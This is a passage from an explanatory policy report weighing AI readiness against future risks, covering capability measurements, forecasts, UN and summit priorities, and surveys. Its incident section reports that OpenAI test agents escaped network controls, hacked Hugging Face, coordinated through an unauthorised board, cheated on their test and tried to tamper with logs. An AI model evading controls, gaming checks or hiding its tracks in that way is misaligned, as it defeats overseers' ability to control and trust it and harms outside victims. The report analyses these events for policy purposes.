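| Measured in tests | Long autonomous tasks, hacking, help with laboratory biology | Timed tasks, simulated networks, a randomised trial | Whether the results carry over to real attacks |
| Only forecast | Loss of control, superintelligence | Trends in AI research, models, expert surveys | Whether it will happen, and when |

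### What has already happened

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of this.

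The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

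Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to.

More staff at OpenAI might not have prevented the attack, because the company already had much of the evidence. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Similarly, the government continued Robodebt despite warnings.

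An outside inspector with regular access and the power to halt a test might have helped, but neither the British nor the American institute has that power. Three investigators learned a good deal in six days, so an inspectorate might not need to be large. However, the investigators already knew something had gone wrong, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June.

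METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would establish whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done worse under other conditions, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR thinks this could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company. To do this without METR, a government would have to hire people with the same skills and give them a legal right to the same access.

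An OpenAI agent also accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A better-staffed agency could restrict access to such a portal more tightly and notice unusual use sooner. But it could not control the agent, so government readiness could at most have blocked the agent's access or cut it short.

People used AI agents as tools in the attacks that Switzerland confirmed in November 2026. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the agents searched for weaknesses, chose methods and planned the next steps largely by themselves. On 26 November, CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* reported five attacks, four of them successful. Three were against operators of critical infrastructure, including providers of electricity, water and telecommunications. A Russian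 news report, *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026), adds that two of those three succeeded but caused no serious disruption.

Other countries have seen the same thing. The Russian report says Italy's incident response team described agents getting into many systems within hours. Daily Maverick reports that Britain's cyber agency had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of that increase might come from agencies getting better at detecting such attacks.

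Better-staffed institutions could probably have prevented many of these intrusions. The Swiss centre says such agents exploit standard or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws. In an interview described in *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026), the centre's head, Florian Schütz, said agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The centre wants organisations to install critical updates within 24 hours, require a second proof of identity at login and give each user as few permissions as possible. This is ordinary security work, and it is the best evidence here for funding readiness.

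The same cases show how better AI can widen the capacity gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human attacker needs three days to find and exploit a newly published flaw, and an AI agent needs six hours. A water company that installs updates within two days is safe from the human attacker but exposed to the agent for 42 hours. Meeting the Swiss target would still leave it exposed for 18 hours, and the company might have to pay for night and weekend shifts to meet it.

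### What researchers have measured

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Researchers record how long skilled people take to finish a set of mostly software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model takes.

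In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of GPT-4 (released March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 (released August 2025) at just over 3.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR said in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. A correction in March had cut the figures for some recent models by up to 20%.

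Small differences in the trend lead to large differences in what governments should expect. METR's January data gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the period since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute, were around four months. The next table shows how much a 16-hour horizon would grow in two years at each rate, counting 40 hours as a working week.

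| Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|
| 196 days | About 5 working weeks |
| 4 months | About 6 months of work |
| 89 days | More than 2 years of work |

A readiness programme that takes five years looks reasonable in the first row but far too slow in the last. The rows are not predictions, because the trend could slow down and METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs. The tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can score, while much of a hospital manager's work has neither.

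A 50% success rate is also more useful to an attacker than to a hospital. No hospital would let a system prescribe drugs if it failed on half its patients. An attacker with the same success rate would get in at least once in five tries about 97% of the time, assuming the tries were independent and the defenders didn't notice the failures. So the horizon understates the danger from misuse relative to the usefulness of AI at work.

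The AI Security Institute has tested hacking ability more directly. In its first trends report, from December 2025, models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In May 2026, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports a more recent test in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and simulated every target, so the figures do not describe the product customers use. But the July incident also involved reduced safeguards and unassigned targets, which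 makes the test harder to dismiss as artificial.

The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though less so than it first appears. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in mid-2025 attempting tasks like those needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so with AI, and about five (6.6%) without it.

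With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling. They concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially help novices complete the whole procedure, but might have helped a little with its parts.

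The trial is still better evidence than the written biology exams on which models had done well, because carrying out the right instructions at a bench is harder than reading them. But it tested novices, so it can't show how much AI helps a trained biologist, and the models were more than a year old by the end of 2026. Repeating it with newer models would cost little compared with the programmes that depend on the answer, and a government that funds readiness could also fund this.

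### AI that speeds up AI research

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that is acting against their interests. The observed incidents are related but much less serious. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. Current systems lack the abilities the worst scenarios require, as Daily Maverick's writer acknowledges. The case for expecting those abilities soon rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help even more.

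METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside a company has come to measuring this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that scores on an index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

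METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models depends a good deal on the method. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary on a little-known site, reports that METR's alternative calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but said it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

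Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed a majority of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave governments to make decisions based on a summary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

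Anthropic's own findings were more cautious. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put the estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, that month's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

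The two organisations therefore disagree less about the numbers than the headlines suggest. Adding newer unreleased models raised the public estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which explains part of the difference. Some of the rest comes from the word "sustained", because a company can double its pace for a few months without showing that it will continue.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting it requires that the company expect or observe progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. In a document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review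 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### What a doubling implies

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

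Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace through labour alone would then take nine times as much labour. She gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees estimate their own productivity gain at about 12 times.

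That agreement is weak support because the figure of 12 came from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. People are bad at judging this, and the programmers who wrongly thought AI had made them faster are an example.

The same model gives a reason to doubt that progress will keep accelerating. To double the pace again, to four times the original rate, the methods would have to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the original labour. Cotra thinks AI could supply that labour, since each better model also speeds up work on the next one. Her extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year. But if experiments limit progress more than her model assumes, extra AI labour would achieve much less. An outsider would need the redacted evidence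 on bottlenecks to judge whether they do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not think AI can build its successor alone yet, but expects it may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him on 30 November as saying that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

### What forecasters expect

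The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts five days after METR's assessment and expects AI to outperform the leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the explosion in capabilities would happen "in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier and reports that most people in the field expect such risks in a few years rather than months.

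Larger panels expect a much slower timetable. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and people with good forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If it did arrive by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the forecasters. The definition was demanding: the system had to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed the panel in April and May, so the answers don't reflect METR's November findings.

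*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than respondents had said a year before. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

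In AI Impacts' survey of researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied. The answers vary too much with the wording to be good inputs for a break-even calculation, but they suggest that more than a few enthusiasts take the danger seriously.

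Several well-known sceptics dispute the short timelines:

- **Yann LeCun**, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text do not learn how the physical world works well enough to plan in it.
- **Andrej Karpathy**, a founding member of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that AI agents could not learn continuously on the job as an employee does, and that fixing this and their other weaknesses would take years.
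- **Ramez Naam**, a technologist and writer, asked *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even as its scores elsewhere rose.
- **Toby Ord**, a philosopher who has written about existential risk, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", because recent gains have depended on increases in computing power that companies will struggle to sustain.

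METR's finding that training compute did not cause the recent acceleration weakens Ord's reason, at least for now, though experiments also use compute. Karpathy gave his interview before the 2026 models came out, so some of his examples are out of date. Naam's objection has held up best, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a company could improve quickly on those without speeding up its hardest research. McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

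### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some famous predictions were much too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, but hospitals have kept hiring them. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By May 2026 it was writing just over 80% at his own company, which uses AI more than almost any other.

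Some warnings of danger have also not come true. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce disinformation. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Forecasts of AI performance on tests have more often underestimated progress. In the 2022 tournament where experts and professional forecasters disagreed so widely about extinction, the forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute now says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

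Even people who expected rapid progress were surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines after publishing *AI 2027* in 2025, then shortened them again during 2026.

These cases are only a selection, and people remember dramatic misses better than forecasts that turned out roughly right. Still, they suggest that forecasters underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and overestimate how soon that will change hospitals, roads or workplaces. This fits the view that diffusion is slow, and it supports focusing on readiness in jobs and public services, where governments may have more time than AI companies claim. It is less reassuring about hacking, which doesn't depend on slow diffusion.

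### Which claims are still speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero. The risk of AI agents breaking into companies no longer fits that definition, although its future scale remains a guess. The help AI gives novices with biological weapons could still turn out to be negligible, but researchers can keep testing it, so "speculative" there means that the evidence is out of date or incomplete. Loss of control over a superintelligent system remains speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, although METR has begun to measure one of the steps that could lead to it.

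"Speculative" therefore describes particular claims about future risks better than it describes the whole subject. A ministry that postponed all work on future risks because they are speculative would delay testing AI agents that have already escaped their controls, as well as studying machines that may never exist.

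## What governments, experts and the public say should come first

In the first half of 2026 the United Nations asked governments, companies, universities and campaign groups which questions about AI they most wanted to work on. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals replied in writing. IT-Online, citing the UN's press release, reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because the UN asked what respondents wanted to work on, the results don't show whether they think AI readiness should come before future risks.

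### What the UN asked

UN officials collected the replies for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, in a resolution that listed seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
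- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- compatibility between national approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The form let each respondent select up to four of these themes that "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", according to the submission from CFG, a European think tank, which reproduced the question. Respondents therefore did not rank the themes, and the UN's ranking presumably comes from counting how many chose each one.

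A count like that can make groups that nearly agree appear to have opposite priorities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments and 100 campaign groups reply. Among the governments, 80 choose capacity and 78 choose safety. Among the campaign groups, 78 choose capacity and 80 choose safety. Governments would then have "placed capacity first" and campaign groups would have "ranked safety first". The press release gives no counts for any group, so the real difference could be this small or very large. At least one respondent, the Global Digital Justice Forum, chose both themes (*Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

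The words "by your entity" may also explain some of the difference between the groups, because each is able to do different things. A government runs schools, pays for broadband and hires regulators, so it can work on capacity. A university department or a campaign group can study unsafe systems or lobby against them, but it can't build a national computing centre.

"Safety" on this form covers more than preventing catastrophe, so a respondent worried about a biased benefits system and one worried about superintelligence could both choose safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In their submissions, respondents disagreed widely about which of these concerns governance should focus on. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted governance grounded in people's lived realities "rather than hypothetical future risks", while CFG complained that the seven themes dealt with what AI does now and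 neglected what might become irreversible.

The respondents were not a representative sample either. The UN issued an open call, so the replies came from people who had heard of it and had time to write. Even if all 193 member states had replied once each, they would have sent only 13% of the 1,500 submissions. About two thirds of member states belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and each government counts once whatever its population, so capacity-building could easily come first among governments. The submissions also came in before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they don't take that incident into account.

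### What came out of Geneva

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named four priorities in his opening speech: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. A transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* shows how much he said about each.

He defined safety as common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of testing them, but he spent longer on children's safety. He proposed that companies pledge to test any system a child can reach, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. His red lines were about human rights, and they required people rather than machines to make the decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. On transparency, he said large AI companies should disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems.

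He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, while public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error". More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training and cooperation network, and he promised to propose a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power.

Guterres did not say which of the four should come first, and one of his warnings combines readiness with future risk. He said that institutions designed to govern machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide".

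The Dialogue's two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging. First, AI has great promise if countries build capacity as well as get access to it. Second, divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist and need sustained investment. Third, human rights, and children in particular, need protection. Fourth, no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

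Testing or limiting frontier AI isn't among the four, although most groups of respondents had put safety first. This may be partly because the General Assembly created the Dialogue in part to help close digital divides. Joris de Mooij gives another reason in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Including every country gives the UN its legitimacy, but it also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Almost any delegation can support more training for poor countries, but common limits on frontier AI would mostly bind the few countries whose companies build it, and those countries can object.

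Agreeing on capacity has also required very little of governments so far. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on promises that governments had already made.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The AI summits that Britain started in 2023 moved from frontier risks towards access and development in a little over two years.

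| Summit | Stated focus | Who supported the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, without Britain or the United States |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, sovereignty, local innovation | More than 90 countries, including China and the United States |

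The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, so readiness was a concern from the start, though a minor one. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance.

The sharpest break came at the Paris summit, where J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, but Britain did so partly because it thought the text included too little about national security. Governments can therefore reject the same declaration for nearly opposite reasons, which a list of signatories doesn't show.

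India was the first host of a global AI summit from the "Global Majority", a term that Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) use in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* for, roughly, the countries outside the rich West. They welcome the Delhi declaration's attention to sovereignty and wider access to AI resources. But they note that it fails to address human rights, its commitments are voluntary, and there is no mechanism to track whether countries carry them out. They also warn that poorer countries could end up renting large companies' models. Such a country might score well on AI use while having little say over the systems it uses.

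The UN had shifted its emphasis toward development and capacity-building before the Paris summit. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. On 1 July 2024, six weeks after the Seoul summit, it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, with more than 140 co-sponsors. This resolution covered only non-military AI and called for helping developing countries with training, infrastructure and technology.

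Some of the shift between the summits probably came from who attended. If each of the 28 countries at Bletchley had kept its view, and 60 others with a stronger interest in skills and computing power had joined them, the text would still have changed. Hosts also choose the agenda. Britain had a new taskforce on frontier AI to promote in 2023, and India wanted to speak for developing countries in 2026.

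But some governments changed their position. The United States signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, then refused to sign the one at Paris under a new president. Britain dropped bias from the work of its AI testing institute in the same month as the Paris summit.

Other meetings in the summer of 2026 also followed their hosts' interests. EIN Presswire's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), issued in Shanghai in July, called for giving "prominence" to cooperation on capacity-building. Chinese companies sell AI systems and equipment abroad, so China has a commercial as well as a diplomatic interest in that emphasis. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in discussions among advanced economies that stressed child safety, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Child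 safety is about as immediate a concern as any in AI governance, and it has become the easiest kind of safety for governments to agree on.

### What African governments write and say

Summit declarations are compromises, so they are a poor guide to what any one government wants. Iluobe and Selvan instead looked at what African governments publish on their own. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten countries and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with national AI strategies or policy frameworks. They read every document in full and rated it by hand because they judged the collection too small and varied for software to classify reliably.

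They rated each strategy for its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and risk, and how specific it was about implementation. They sorted the countries into three types. Development Champions, such as Ethiopia and Zambia, present AI mainly as a source of growth. Governance Advocates, such as Kenya and South Africa, stress ethics and regulation. Strategic Balancers, such as Nigeria and Rwanda, emphasize both growth and governance.

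All 14 strategies, counting the African Union's, got a high rating for development. So did ten of the 11 sets of speeches, Morocco's being the exception. Ratings for safety varied much more:

| Rating for safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 1 |
| Medium-high | 5 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 3 |
| Low | 6 | 4 |

Ten of these governments and bodies appear in both columns. Four of them, Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia, gave more attention to safety in their strategies than in their speeches, and only South Africa did the reverse. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high and its speeches low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Speeches may better show what leaders care about, since officials often write strategies with foreign donors and foreign examples in mind. But leaders also tailor their speeches to their audiences,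 including investors, who like optimism.

Iluobe and Selvan found that when safety did come up, it nearly always concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs, which they call "proximate" risks. Governments paid little attention to longer-term, "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power or advanced systems with harmful goals. Iluobe and Selvan think the reason is partly practical. Someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned can complain to a regulator, who probably has a law to use, but dependence on foreign technology has no obvious victim, and it isn't obvious which office should deal with it.

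Iluobe and Selvan, who argue against treating safety as a luxury, also argue that early choices lock countries in. A ministry that signs a long contract for a foreign company's cloud service, trains its staff on it and writes its data rules around it will find all three hard to undo. A government that waits ten years to think about dependence may have no affordable alternative by then. Other countries are already writing the standards for advanced AI, and African governments may have to accept rules they had no part in making.

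The lock-in argument is strong for contracts, data and technical standards, because decisions about them are being made now, some by African governments. It is weaker for loss of control over frontier AI, because an African ministry has little influence over how American and Chinese companies train their models, whether it starts work this year or in ten years. The lock-in argument also supports some spending on readiness, since a country without engineers or lawyers who can negotiate a contract is more likely to get locked in. Not every African leader would put AI readiness first either. Iluobe and Selvan cite the Nigerian banker Tony Elumelu, who thinks the continent has no business discussing AI while people there still lack basic electricity.

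Their evidence has several weaknesses. Two people rated a small set of texts, but they don't report the usual check of rating the documents separately and counting how often they agreed. The line between "medium" and "medium-high" could therefore depend on one rater's judgment. They say 12 countries supplied strategies but list 13. All but one of the 14 strategies got the same rating for specificity, so that measure hardly distinguishes between them.

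More seriously, their tables rate safety as a whole and don't separate proximate from structural risks. The claim that governments neglect the longer-term risks therefore rests on the pair's reading of the texts, not on a published count. That reading is plausible, and other researchers could test it by counting the passages. The pair also left out some material because of language and translation problems. They thank attendees of a 2026 Effective Altruism conference in London for inspiring some of their thinking, and many people in that movement already give high priority to catastrophic AI risk.

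The study describes what governments chose to say when AI was the subject. Iluobe and Selvan state that it doesn't measure what governments did, and they expect the many African countries without any strategy to be paying even less attention to safety.

### What researchers, officials and the public say

Opinion surveys have an advantage over submissions and speeches because the people running them choose whom to ask, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

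AI researchers worry about both present and future harms. In the late-2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality. About 70% said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did then, but they did not have to say what society should do less of.

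There is less evidence about officials. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and most supported government oversight. Many also reported a gap in their own capacity, saying they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. But local American officials don't negotiate at the UN or run national budgets, so their answers can't show what finance ministers in Ghana or Bangladesh think.

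Two 2023 polls of the American public by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, show how much the wording of a question matters. In one, 59% agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the other, which asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. The same people could give both answers, because they can call AI risk a priority without ranking it above other dangers, whereas the second poll made them choose one. The two results could therefore be used to support opposite decisions about whether to fund an AI safety institute.

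In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about 13 present and future AI challenges, from biased hiring software to advanced systems whose goals conflict with human values. Respondents rated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. Surveillance, fake content online, AI-assisted cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, and AI agents had not yet attacked anyone, so AI-assisted cyberattacks were still a prediction.

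Most comparisons between richer and poorer countries come from questions about how people feel about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how they felt about its growing use in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with only 16% of South Koreans, so wealth doesn't explain the difference. Wealth does seem to affect how much people have heard about AI. Roughly half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

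An international survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, published the same year, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, against 39% in advanced ones. But 70% of all respondents thought AI needed regulation, so higher trust in emerging economies doesn't necessarily mean that people there want governments to ignore AI safety. People who answer online surveys in poorer countries also tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the general population. Given this and the low awareness of AI that Pew found in Kenya and India, the views of most people whom readiness programmes are supposed to help are still largely unknown.

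None of these surveys asked people to divide a budget between teachers and AI testers. A better survey would explain what each sum could buy, offer several ways to split the budget, and then ask again after telling respondents that the danger might come in five years instead of thirty. If their answers changed, the dispute would be largely about timing; otherwise, it would be more about whose losses people think should count.

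### What a government's answer can tell a minister

Stated priorities are good evidence of interests and constraints. The small country in the earlier example would bear 2% of a $10 trillion loss. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, its $100 million would have to remove 15% of the world's risk to do better than readiness. At a 10% chance, it would still have to remove 1.5%, which one small country's budget is very unlikely to do. Its government would choose capacity-building in either case, so the UN can learn almost nothing from its answer about how likely the catastrophe is.

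An organisation whose donors pay it to study catastrophic risks will likewise put safety first, whether the danger is five or fifty years away.

Their answers are still useful for negotiating. If most governments want capacity and a few want limits on frontier AI, a deal could offer both, for example by paying for evaluators in Nairobi in return for support for common testing rules. Guterres's proposed fund might be a place to start, if governments put money into it. But counting submissions can't show whether paying for evaluators would reduce harm faster than spending the same money on teachers.

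## Whether concern for one kind of risk takes attention or money from the other

Concern about future AI risks may not take attention, money or staff from AI readiness, though people who would put readiness first often assume that it does. Such crowding out is plausible because all three are limited, but they could come from elsewhere. A newspaper that runs a story about superintelligence might drop one about football instead of one about biased software, and a minister might fund an AI testing body from the roads budget. Worry about one danger could even make people notice others from the same technology.

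Narayanan used to argue that talk of AI catastrophe distracted people from present harms. In 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

He admitted this in response to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. For that paper, the two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

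In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about present harms such as biased decisions, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

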